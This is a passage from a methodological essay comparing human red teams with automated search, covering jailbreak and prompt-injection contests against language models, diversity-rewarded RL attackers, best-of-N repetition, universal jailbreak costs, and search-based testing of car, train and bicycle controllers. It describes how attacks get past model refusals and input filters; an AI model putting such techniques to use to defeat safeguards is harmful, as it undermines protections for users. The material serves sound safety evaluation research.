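*Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) uses both estimates to decide when a catalogue of software flaws is complete. It requires the chance of a new category to be below 5% and the estimated number of missing categories to be below one. The invented set would fail both tests. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies similar reasoning to situations that a machine-learning system may meet after deployment. Red-teamers of language models seem to have made little use of this reasoning so far.

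One difficulty is deciding when two attacks are of the same kind. Counting paraphrases as separate kinds inflates the number of kinds seen once (*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, 2026). The estimate is 100% if the tester treats every wording as its own kind, since all 20 attacks are then unique, but 5% if the tester sorts by topic alone, since only malware then appears once.

The estimate also assumes independent draws from one distribution, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) states, but an optimiser's tests are not independent. If the invented search found 80 more fraud attacks that use a fictional story, the estimate would fall from 10% to 2%, even though the search had not explored any new area.

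### Why a rewarded attacker repeats itself

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning are especially prone to repeating one tactic. If one tactic succeeds 60% of the time and another 30%, an attacker rewarded only for success gets the most reward by always using the first, because the reward for an attack doesn't shrink when it is repeated.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward in two ways. They first had a language model write thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for grading success. The attacker earned more if its first attempt stayed close to an example attack for its goal, which discouraged it from using one attack for everything. They then let it make several attempts in a row and rewarded later ones for differing from those before:

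reward = success × (1 − similarity to the closest earlier attempt) × length factor.

Because the terms are multiplied, a near-copy scores low even if it works. An attempt with 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference scores at most 0.09, while one with 0.6 and 0.5 can score up to 0.30. The length factor is meant to stop attackers from looking original by adding irrelevant text. In one version, Beutel and colleagues also removed the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so that the comparison would measure style rather than topic.

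The attacker models were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives averages for jailbreaks over ten attempts per goal. A style diversity of 0 means the styles are identical, and higher values mean they vary more.

| Attacker | Success rate per attempt | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 96% | 0.05 |
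| Given varied goals and examples | 89% | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.38 |
| Same, with difference measured on style only | 79% | 0.48 |

The full method lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points and greatly increased measured variety. But the last attacker was trained on almost the same measure that the table reports, and its success rate varied by about 13 points between training runs. The goals also contributed less than the design suggests. When Beutel and colleagues graded the attacks against their assigned goals, the attackers trained over several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to trigger a general moderation classifier, which supplied half of the success reward. An earlier method that rewards novelty scored 0.21 for style diversity, but a human reader found its attacks fairly uniform.

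*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gets variety from a collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics gathered from the internet. An earlier system, WildTeaming, combined these at random. Zymet and colleagues instead train a small neural network to predict which combinations will work and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. On each trial, the program samples 500 random combinations, draws a plausible score for each from the network's prediction, and passes the highest-scoring one to the attacker. Combinations with uncertain predictions sometimes get high scores, so the search keeps trying unfamiliar ones. The program doesn't reuse a combination that has succeeded.

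In 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, random combination produced 876 successes from 864 different requests. A setting that favours exploration produced 1,552 successes from 1,321 requests, with attacks about as varied as those from random combination. This improvement on both counts suggests that variety need not reduce success when the starting point is random. A more aggressive setting produced 4,500 successes but from only 1,052 requests, and the average similarity between attacks rose from 0.26 to 0.35, although it still used 2,933 tactics. Both settings are limited to tactics in the collection, but the attacker model may add something of its own when it writes the attack.

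### The coverage of human teams

What human testers try depends on who they are and what they are asked to do. Ahmad and colleagues note that red teams can vary in professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages, among other things. Outside experts may add to the topics that the developer's staff first chose. How testers reach the model also matters. Those who can program can test it in bulk through a programming interface, while a chat window suits those who can't and is closer to what customers see.

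A team's coverage can therefore be mapped on a grid of its testers' topics, languages and technical skill. Five topics, four languages and three skill levels make 60 combinations. Ten testers who each take one topic, speak two of the languages and have one skill level can cover at most 20 of them. If another team's only tester with a second language worked on privacy, a lack of foreign-language fraud attacks in the results is not evidence that the chatbot resists them.

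Open contests have no assigned roles, but they still leave gaps. In Damianakis and Psounis's sample of 4,000 *LLMail-Inject* attacks, only 4% tried to place the assistant in a different situation or role, and 12% tried to dictate the form of its reply. Entrants may have tried these tactics and dropped them, or copied what worked for others. Either way, hundreds of people tested some kinds of attack only lightly. Damianakis and Psounis also note that English is overrepresented in the public collections as a whole.

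### From a test set to a deployment

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before customers send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try, so they measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply shows the behaviour being tested for. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

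Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues find that, for large n, −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. Suppose that one in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. Multiplying n by ten then cuts −log₁₀ Q(n) by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest values in the test set.

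A deployment can also fail without any especially dangerous query. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

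These forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the experiments, both came from one Claude model following one instruction for each substance, so the results don't show how well the method would work with real users. The forecasts also assume that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers, and that the trend continues beyond the range tested, which was at most a thousandfold. The tester must also name the behaviour first, as with any search objective.

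### Who draws the categories

All of these measures describe how attacks are spread over categories that someone has already chosen, most plainly when the categories are a grid or a list of harms. With embeddings, the encoder's training determines which texts count as similar, and with Good–Turing estimates, the tester's rule for merging attacks determines which ones count as new. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to avoiding this. It uses no predefined grid and groups attacks by their wording as the search proceeds, but someone still has to choose how to compare the wording. If the invented chatbot had also been giving customers the wrong refund terms, every figure for the 20 attacks would be the same, because nobody had made refunds a topic.

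## When two success rates can be compared

Comparisons between people and programs usually rest on a success rate, but different kinds of success rate can give different rankings. Suppose three people and a search program attack the same agent in the same ten scenarios, with these invented results.

| Attacker | Attempts | Successes | Success rate per attempt | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
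| Ana | 100 | 10 | 10% | 6 |
| Ben | 100 | 4 | 4% | 3 |
| Carla | 100 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| All three people | 300 | 15 | 5% | 8 |
| Search program | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 5 |

The success rate per attempt is the share of submitted attacks that succeed. It is 8% for the search and 5% for the people. The success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds within the budget. It is 50% for the search and 80% for the people. The success rate per attacker is the share of scenarios that one attacker breaks alone. The people average 33%, which is below the search's 50%, but Ana reaches 60%.

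A success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the contest with the marketing email, entrants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes among 271,588 tries, or 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would give 12.8%.

The choice of rate also affects comparisons between models. Per attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 (8.5% against 0.5%). Per scenario, it was less than three times as vulnerable, because entrants broke Gemini in all 37 main scenarios and Opus in 13 of them.

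### At least one success in k tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 22% in 50 tries and about 92% in 500. Repeating the same request can therefore work as an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. A judge scored how specific and convincing the replies were. It counted no successes with one reply per request. With 100 replies per request, it counted successes on half of the requests, although some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

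Real attempts are rarely independent. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios if spread evenly. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in 80% of scenarios, or about 30, but entrants broke only 13.

One reason is that some scenarios are harder than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large k, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), much more slowly than the formula above implies. Here α is one of the distribution's two parameters. In each column of the table below, the average chance per try is 0.5%.

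| Tries per scenario | All scenarios at 0.5% | Half at 1%, half at zero | Beta distribution (α = 0.1, β = 19.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 20% | 12% |
| 500 | 92% | 50% | 28% |
| 5,000 | nearly 100% | 50% | 43% |

Attackers also learn from earlier attempts, which can make later ones more likely to succeed. In the contest, successes against several models began to rise faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because entrants had found strategies they could reuse. One entrant succeeded with 63 nearly identical versions of a template, across 21 scenarios and nine models, which is closer to one discovery than to 63.

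### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, much as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates how a treatment would do in future patients. To define that quantity, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have and how often each occurs, what resources and access the attacker has, and how several attempts at one goal combine into a single result.

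They argue that two rates are comparable if two conditions hold. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this condition. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to measure.

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison in which an attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and GCG scored 31%. For each request, Generation Exploitation sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings and kept the best of the 392. GCG got only one reply per request, although preparing it took far more computation. A request with a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries, so the gap is weak evidence of which attack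 is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone works. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one unchanged, 50 times, to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature (a setting that makes replies more random). At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak had scored 88%, and many of the others had scored below 60%. These figures are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges. Still, a new attack that uses many tries should at least beat plain repetition.

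In a related experiment, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at most temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests but raised the chance for others from almost zero to a small probability, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

Several of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples concern validity. The 160 requests were supposed to break companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence of danger. Judging errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. A judge with 80% accuracy on each of two such systems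 can give them success rates of 46% and 60% if it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

### Conditions for comparing people with programs

People and programs should attack the same version of the target, with the same access. Suppose that people break 8 of 20 scenarios in March, and a search breaks 4 of 20 in June, after the developer has added a filter. The filter could explain the whole difference. Replaying the March attacks in June would help only partly, because people who ran into the filter would have changed their attacks. If the search can read the agent's reasoning and the people can't, the result partly measures how useful the reasoning is. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off their filters for the contest, so the contest's success rates are a poor baseline for a search on the finished products.

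Both rates should also use the same success criterion. Suppose that 30 of 100 human attacks make an agent send a forbidden email, but the agent also finishes its user's task in only 12 of those cases. A search that gets the email sent in 25 of 100 attempts does worse than the people if only the email counts, but appears to do better if the people's attacks must also let the agent finish the user's task. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran could have led to this kind of mismatch, because its website required entrants to complete both the attacker's task and the user's, while the search had to complete only the attacker's. For their main results, they therefore counted a human attack as successful if it completed the attacker's task.

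Giving people and programs the same budget is harder, because they make different numbers of attempts for the same time or money. Suppose a tester makes 40 attempts in two hours, costs $100 and finds failures in six scenarios. An automated search makes 40 queries a minute at five cents each. It finds failures in three scenarios with 40 queries, seven with the 2,000 queries that $100 buys, and nine with the 4,800 it can make in two hours. The tester does better when the number of attempts is equal, but the search does better when the money or time is equal. A fair report would give all three comparisons.

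Changing the budgets can reverse the ranking of two attacks even when both are automated. On the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that puts it into a fixed story. The rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could collect up to 25 replies per request and the story attack could collect one, but 50 points lower when each could collect up to five. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

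Finally, the tester should say whether "people" means the best person, the average entrant or the whole crowd. If 100 people each have an independent 3% chance of breaking a scenario, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will break it. A search that breaks it in 60% of runs looks worse than the crowd if it runs once, but four independent runs would have a 97% chance of at least one success. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the pooled crowd did better than a single run of the search, but two of the three people who attempted every shared scenario did worse than that run.

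The average entrant in a contest may have barely taken part. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the 50 most active of the 464 entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 tries each, compared with about 80 each for the others.

### What the prizes reward

Scoring rules can change a success rate without changing anyone's skill. Suppose a contest pays once for each broken scenario. An entrant who first succeeds on the fiftieth attempt moves on, with a success rate of 2%. If the contest instead pays for the shortest working attack, the same entrant submits 50 shortened versions, of which 30 work. The success rate is now 31%, but the entrant has still broken only one scenario.

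Nasr and colleagues' contest had a rule of the second kind. Besides deducting points for length, it offered $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and anyone could take over the prize by finding a shorter one. This may help explain why 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash when it had no defence, but 23.8% succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard screened its inputs. It seems more likely that entrants who had found a way past the filter kept submitting variations than that the filter made the model easier to attack.

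### The cost of each failure

Human hours and computer time can be compared by dividing the cost of a campaign by the number of failures it found. Timm, Struppek and colleagues did this in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biological threats or hacking. They made 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random. These included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could estimate only a minimum cost for those models.

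An experienced red-teamer then chose 500 combinations, which included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues give no cost per jailbreak for this approach. If the expert had charged $5,000, the fee would have been about $13 per Grok jailbreak and $22 per Gemini jailbreak, before the cost of running the attacks. The expert's advantage is smaller if the aim is to find different kinds of failure, because the chosen attacks relied on a few effective techniques and mostly exploited weaknesses that the random ones had already exposed. The published costs assume that the attacker already has Timm and colleagues' software.

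A cost per failure should include the runs that found nothing. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) makes this point about software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found. The run that found one prominent flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole campaign of about 1,000 runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was at most about $417 to $833, not counting the work of confirming findings and removing duplicates.

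Contests can look cheap for a similar reason. The contest described by Dziemian and colleagues had a $40,000 prize pool and produced 8,648 successes, which works out to $4.63 each, but this leaves out the organisers' costs and the time of everyone who won nothing.

### Whether only the strongest attacker matters

A defender might reply that these comparisons are irrelevant, because an attacker needs only one successful attack. Nasr and colleagues take this view of defences, arguing that a defence should be judged by how well it holds up against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing power. They don't count a defence as secure merely because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of ordinary processors.

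Whether any failure has been found is the right standard for testing a claim that a system is robust, because one counterexample refutes the claim regardless of who found it or how much effort it took. The tester can combine people and programs freely, without equalising their budgets. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exclude red-teaming from their argument when its purpose is to show that a failure exists.

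But the standard can't rank systems that have all failed. Entrants broke all 13 models in the contest at least once, so by this standard Opus and Gemini did equally badly, although Opus resisted far more of the attempts. A developer with $10,000 also can't use the standard to decide whether to hire testers or run a search, because that depends on how many new failures each would find for the money.

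One success also doesn't show that an attack is reliable, which matters to an attacker who may get only one chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the usual measure, the chance of at least one success in k tries, with the chance that all k succeed. For an attack that works half the time, ten independent tries give 99.9% on the first measure and 0.1% on the second. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many of the attacks failed.

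A system that survives the strongest attacker in a test might still fail against a stronger one who did not take part.

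## Engineers and search on control software

Researchers who compare people with automated search on control software rarely give both equal budgets. They often run a new search on a system that engineers have already tested by hand and check whether it finds anything the engineers missed. In a few experiments, the same people test with and without an automated tool, but the participants are students and the programs are small.

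### A supercharger flap

For *Search-Based Automated Testing of Continuous Controllers* (2014), Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues worked with the car-parts supplier Delphi to test a controller for a supercharger, which raises an engine's air pressure at low speeds. The controller sets the pressure by moving a flap between 0 (open) and 1 (closed). Its model has 443 blocks in Simulink, a graphical language for building and simulating control systems. Of these, 242 make up the controller and 201 simulate the equipment it acts on. The researchers also tested a public 21-block model of a small electric motor so that others could repeat the work.

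In each test, the controller holds the flap at one position and then moves it to another, so two numbers define a test. The search has five objectives, including how far the flap overshoots its target and how long it takes to get close. None has a pass mark, because some of the limits depend on each customer's hardware. The search therefore looks for the worst behaviour, and engineers decide whether what it finds is acceptable.

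In its first stage, the method divides the input space into 100 squares and runs at least ten random tests in each. This took an average of 1,477 simulations of 31 seconds each, or about 13 hours. Delphi's engineers then chose the squares that matter most in practice, such as those where the flap starts or ends nearly closed, since damage is more likely there. In the second stage, hill climbing makes small random changes to the worst test in a chosen square and keeps any change that makes the behaviour worse. Each search used 100 simulations and took about an hour.

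Hill climbing did slightly better than random sampling with the same number of simulations. In one square for the supercharger, the average results of all the methods were within 1% of each other. The second stage raised the objective above the worst case from the first stage by about 5.5% for the motor, and by 7.8% and 3.5% in two squares for the supercharger. Simulated annealing, which several falsification tools use, never did better than random sampling.

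The gap between the search and Delphi's engineers was much larger. In one generated test, the flap overshot its target by about 0.2, compared with at most about 0.05 in manual testing. In another, the flap took 150 milliseconds to get close to its target, compared with at most about 50 in manual testing. The search produced 15 worst cases. The engineers considered six tolerable and nine violations, and they had found none of those nine by hand.

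Most of this gap probably came from the number of simulations. If the 7.8% improvement also applied to the error of 0.2, the random first stage had already found an error of nearly 0.19. Matinnejad and colleagues write that engineers at most companies test manually by running a small number of simulations chosen from experience, but they don't report how many Delphi had run. The engineers also contributed to the search's result by choosing which areas the second stage would search.

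### Running the tests on hardware

Delphi's engineers then repeated the 15 tests with a mixture of real devices and more realistic simulations in place of the environment model. The three violations that involved slow responses disappeared, so they had come from inaccuracies in the environment model and not from the controller. The other six, which involved overshooting or undershooting, happened again. The engineers found no defect in the controller that explained them, and suspected that the configuration settings were wrong for a real car. The six tolerable cases remained tolerable.

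The nine violations therefore led to no confirmed bugs in the controller. They were still useful, because engineers who tune a controller on an inaccurate environment model may tune it badly. A search may be especially likely to find such inaccuracies because it looks for extreme behaviour, which a mistake in the model can produce. An optimiser can thus exploit a simulator's errors much as it exploits a judge's.

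The opposite mismatch, in which a controller behaves well in simulation but fails on the road, is more dangerous and harder to find. The search gives such a test a good score, so repeating only the simulator's worst cases on hardware is unlikely to reveal the failure. Engineers would also need to repeat some tests that looked harmless in simulation. The six tolerable cases are only a small sample of those.

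### The same people by hand and with a search

In *Tester Interactivity makes a Difference in Search-Based Software Testing* (Marculescu, Poulding and colleagues, 2015), 58 master's students in Sweden each spent 45 minutes writing tests by hand and 45 minutes using an interactive search, in random order. They tested a program that sorts 60 points into groups. It wasn't control software, but the researchers chose it because it was about as complex as some of the embedded software made by a company they had worked with.

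The students had to build a set of tests that covered many interesting behaviours. In the search session, they used sliders to set the importance of six measures, such as how well separated the groups were. The program then optimised the weighted sum of these measures, and the students saved the tests they found interesting. They saved 4,154 tests in the search sessions (about 72 per student) and 461 in the manual sessions (about 8 per student).

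Marculescu and colleagues sorted all these tests into six clusters by how the program behaved. Two clusters contained only tests from the search, which made up 46% of the search's total. Two others contained only tests that the same students had produced by hand, which made up 29% of the manual total.

The search saved nine times as many tests, so it might have reached more behaviours simply because it had more tests. That can't explain why it missed behaviours that the students found with far fewer. A more likely reason is that the search always pushed each measure in the same direction. It tried to reduce the number of groups, for instance, and tended to discard tests that scored badly, while students working by hand could keep any test they liked.

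The experiment supports using both methods, but it does not show whether either one finds more faults, because nobody counted faults. The choice of six clusters was also arbitrary, and most of the students had no industrial experience. In an earlier trial with a few of the company's own engineers, the search similarly produced useful tests that the engineers said they would not have considered.

### Tests that try to run every branch

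Automated testing did less well in a study of train software. In *A Comparative Study of Manual and Automated Testing for Industrial Control Software*, Enoiu, Čaušević and colleagues compared two sets of tests for 61 programs from a Bombardier Transportation train control system. The company's engineers had written one set from the specifications, and a tool called CompleteTest generated the other, with a limit of ten minutes per program. To measure fault detection, the researchers made 5,161 faulty copies of the programs, each with one small change, and counted how many each set exposed. The table gives averages per program.

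| | Engineers' tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Faulty copies exposed | 86.3% | 82.9% |
| Number of tests | 12.8 | 7.4 |
| Time | 165 minutes | 19 minutes |

The generated tests achieved about the same code coverage in roughly a tenth of the time, but they were no better at exposing faults. The difference of about three percentage points in the engineers' favour could be due to chance. Adding generated tests until both sets were the same size didn't give the tool an advantage either. The 165 minutes is an average of three engineers' estimates, since nobody had timed the original work.

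This result depends on what CompleteTest searches for, which is inputs that make every decision in the program come out true at least once and false at least once. Suppose a program should sound an alarm if sensor A or sensor B trips. Two tests are enough for full coverage, one in which only A trips and one in which neither trips. If a programmer used "exclusive or" by mistake, the alarm would sound only when exactly one sensor trips, but the program would still pass both tests with full coverage. Only a test in which both sensors trip would expose the mistake.

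A tester who reads "sound the alarm if at least one sensor trips" has a reason to test that case. The engineers' tests exposed 24% more of the faulty copies in which a logical operation had become "exclusive or".

A search for violated requirements would also be directed toward it, because the search's objective would come from the rule about the alarm. It would look for inputs that trip a sensor without setting off the alarm. CompleteTest has no such rule. It stops when every decision has had both outcomes, and a person has to work out whether the program's outputs were correct. The study is therefore evidence about code coverage as a goal, and it doesn't contradict what Matinnejad and colleagues found at Delphi.

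A second study by the same group, *A Controlled Experiment in Testing of Safety-Critical Embedded Software*, separates the effect of the goal from the effect of automation. Enoiu, Čaušević and colleagues asked 23 master's students to test two industrial programs in three ways. One program was part of a nuclear plant's shutdown system, and the other controlled fans on a train. The table shows the average share of faulty program copies the tests exposed and the average time taken.

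| Method | Nuclear program | Train program |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, from the specification | 93.9% (58 min) | 98.6% (32 min) |
| By hand, for code coverage | 72.3% (30 min) | 88.8% (26 min) |
| CompleteTest | 72.5% (4.5 min) | 90.8% (4.1 min) |

The students exposed about as many faults as CompleteTest when they aimed for code coverage, and many more when they worked from the specification. The goal therefore seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a program chose the inputs.

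Some of the difference came from the number of tests. For the nuclear program, the students wrote an average of 33 tests from the specification, while CompleteTest generated about five. Random test suites as large as the students' found more faults in that program than CompleteTest did, but fewer than the students did.

### A score partly written by an engineer

ATheNA, one of the tools in the ARCH-COMP competition, adds an engineer's knowledge to a search for violated requirements. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, define its objective as

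f = p · f_a + (1 − p) · f_m,

where f_a is the automatic score (the robustness value), f_m is a score that an engineer writes, and p is a weight between 0 and 1. The search tries to make f as low as possible.

An engineer testing the requirement that a car stay below 120 might define f_m as the average brake setting minus the average throttle setting. A drive with an average throttle of 80 and an average brake of 10 would score −70, while one with a throttle of 40 and a brake of 30 would score −10. The search would rank the first drive ahead of the second, even if neither car had come close to 120.

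A score like this can help with the gear requirements, because a small change in throttle often leaves the robustness value the same but still changes a score based on the pedals. For the requirement that the car stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds, Formica and colleagues wrote a score that favoured throttle settings close to 35, 0 and 50 at the start of the drive.

They tested seven weights on 39 combinations of a requirement and an input range, with 50 runs of up to 300 simulations for each. The table shows the share of runs that found a counterexample in five of these combinations.

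| Requirement | Written score only | Equal mixture | Robustness value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gear lasts 2.5 s | 36% | 12% | 4% |
| Fourth gear lasts 2.5 s | 62% | 50% | 4% |
| If engine below 3000, speed below 35 | 40% | 96% | 100% |
| Fourth and fifth cars regain a gap of 8 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Speed below 120, altered pedal ranges | 78% | 78% | 18% |

For the gears, the written score was much better than the robustness value, but it was much worse for the requirement that combines engine speed and road speed. An equal mixture of the two was often close to the better one but sometimes well below it, as on first gear. Only the mixture broke the requirement about the gap of 8, and it did so in just three of 50 runs.

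Formica and colleagues report that two versions of the mixture found 7.9% and 11.9% more failures overall than the robustness value alone, and 8.1% and 12.1% more than the written scores alone. They chose the weights for this comparison using results from the same benchmark, which probably favours the mixture. An engineer with a new system wouldn't know the best weight in advance.

The written scores also didn't come from the engineers who built the models. Formica reverse-engineered each model in about five hours by reading about it, examining its structure and running about ten inputs. The three researchers then took about five minutes to write a score for each requirement. They argue that engineers who know a system well would write better scores. That is plausible, but someone who overlooked a situation when designing a controller may overlook it again when writing a score. A mistaken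 score can also direct the search towards inputs that cause no failures.

In a small trial, two undergraduates wrote scores for six requirements after reading short descriptions of the models. Each score took about six minutes to write, and 8 of the 12 led to a counterexample in a single run of up to 1,500 simulations. It is hard to tell how much the scores contributed without a comparison with random sampling on the same runs. These experiments show how engineers can improve a search, but none included people testing by hand, so they don't show whether a search finds failures better than engineers do.

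### An electric bicycle

HECATE, a related tool, starts from an engineer's existing test. The engineer replaces a fixed number in the test, such as a requested speed of 10, with a range, and HECATE tries values from that range. In *Test Case Generation for Simulink Models*, Marzella, Bisceglia and colleagues (2025) used it on two alternative controllers for an electric bicycle's motor. The motor's speed must never be negative, reach 170 revolutions per minute, or exceed the speed the rider has requested.

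The tests used six patterns of requested speed, for a total of 36 experiments, each with ten runs of up to 50 simulations. HECATE found failures in 30 of the experiments, and the engineer who had developed the controllers confirmed the faults. Before this, the engineers had tried only a limited set of standard speed patterns.

The experiments took 1 hour 17 minutes on average, but this figure seems to cover all ten runs. The shortest experiment took just under 12 minutes, the time needed for ten 72-second simulations, one per run. If so, a single run took about eight minutes on average on an ordinary laptop.

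Marzella and colleagues describe this as search-based testing, but they set HECATE to choose values uniformly at random, so no score guided it. Many failures were common enough to find without a score. In five of the 12 experiments on the rider's requested speed, the first simulation in each of the ten runs failed. The study shows that automation helped the engineer, but it isn't evidence for guided search.

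Random sampling makes one of the negative results more informative. With one of the controllers, HECATE never found a negative speed in 500 simulations for each of the six patterns. If those simulations were independent, they show with 95% confidence that, for any given pattern, fewer than about 0.6% of the values in the range would cause this failure. The bound applies only to the model and those patterns.

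The model was unfinished. It left out the mechanical brakes, the gears and the force of the cyclist's pedalling, and the engineer expected some problems at this stage. One of the confirmed faults was that the bicycle could not slow down quickly enough, which adding the brakes may fix. The 83% success rate therefore can't be used to predict how often HECATE would find failures in a finished product.

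Formica, Lawford and Menghi (2025) defend this kind of study in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge*. They agree with an earlier argument that "generalizability is overrated", and would rather researchers analyse a few systems closely with experts than report success rates for many. They point out that detailed studies are slow, giving the example of a cruise-control model that took eight months to develop and test. They also report that guided search helps mainly when failures are hard to find, which fits the bicycle results.

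Understanding what a failure means requires close analysis. A success rate alone would not have revealed that three of Delphi's nine violations came from the environment model. But a company deciding whether to hire testers or run a search needs to know how often each does better, and it can't learn that from a few cases chosen by a tool's developers. Menghi co-wrote this paper and the ATheNA and bicycle studies.

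### Unrealistic inputs and missing requirements

A search can also find real violations that nobody needs to fix. In some experiments on the simulated car's speed requirement, Formica and colleagues raised the maximum throttle from 100 to 110 and lowered the strongest braking from 325 to 100. With the written score alone, the share of successful runs rose from 2% to 78%. The new ranges helped compare the search methods, which had all done about equally badly with the old ones, but a carmaker would learn little from a counterexample that needed 110% throttle.

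The engineers at Delphi dealt with this problem by choosing the regions that the second stage would search. This meant the second stage could not find failures anywhere else, so the result depended on the engineers being right about how people use the car.

Running more simulations doesn't help when a requirement is missing. All three of the bicycle's requirements concern the motor's speed, and none limits how much power it may use, although Marzella and colleagues mention that rapid acceleration can drain the battery faster. A controller could meet all three and still empty the battery halfway through a normal ride. HECATE would report no failure, but a rider would notice the problem.

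## Human red teams and search on language models

Researchers who test language models have compared people and programs more directly than researchers who test control software, sometimes on the same scenarios and against the same models. In a 2024 study, people did far better than programs. In October 2025, a crowd of people still beat an automated search, but two of the three individuals in the comparison did not. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Automated attackers improved over this period, but the definition of the human result also changed between studies, and the 13% is probably not the share of scenarios that people broke.

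### Conversations against single messages

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compares human attackers with six automated attacks on models that had special defences against giving harmful answers. The test used 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. The defences' developers had reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks, some close to zero. The human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of the behaviours.

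The study also pooled the six automated attacks, counting a behaviour as broken if any of them worked, to give an upper limit on their combined performance. The automated results for CYGNET, a closed-source defence, came from an earlier paper, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly with the human results.

People could hold a conversation with the model, while each automated attack had to fit into a single message. In a conversation, an attacker can begin with something harmless, see how the model responds and move towards the real request in small steps. The people's advantage may therefore have come from the extra turns rather than from any uniquely human ability. To test this, researchers would have had to limit people to one message or let a program hold a conversation.

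The result still showed a weakness in the defences. Their low scores showed only that they resisted one kind of attack, and a real attacker can send a second message.

### Scripts on Crucible

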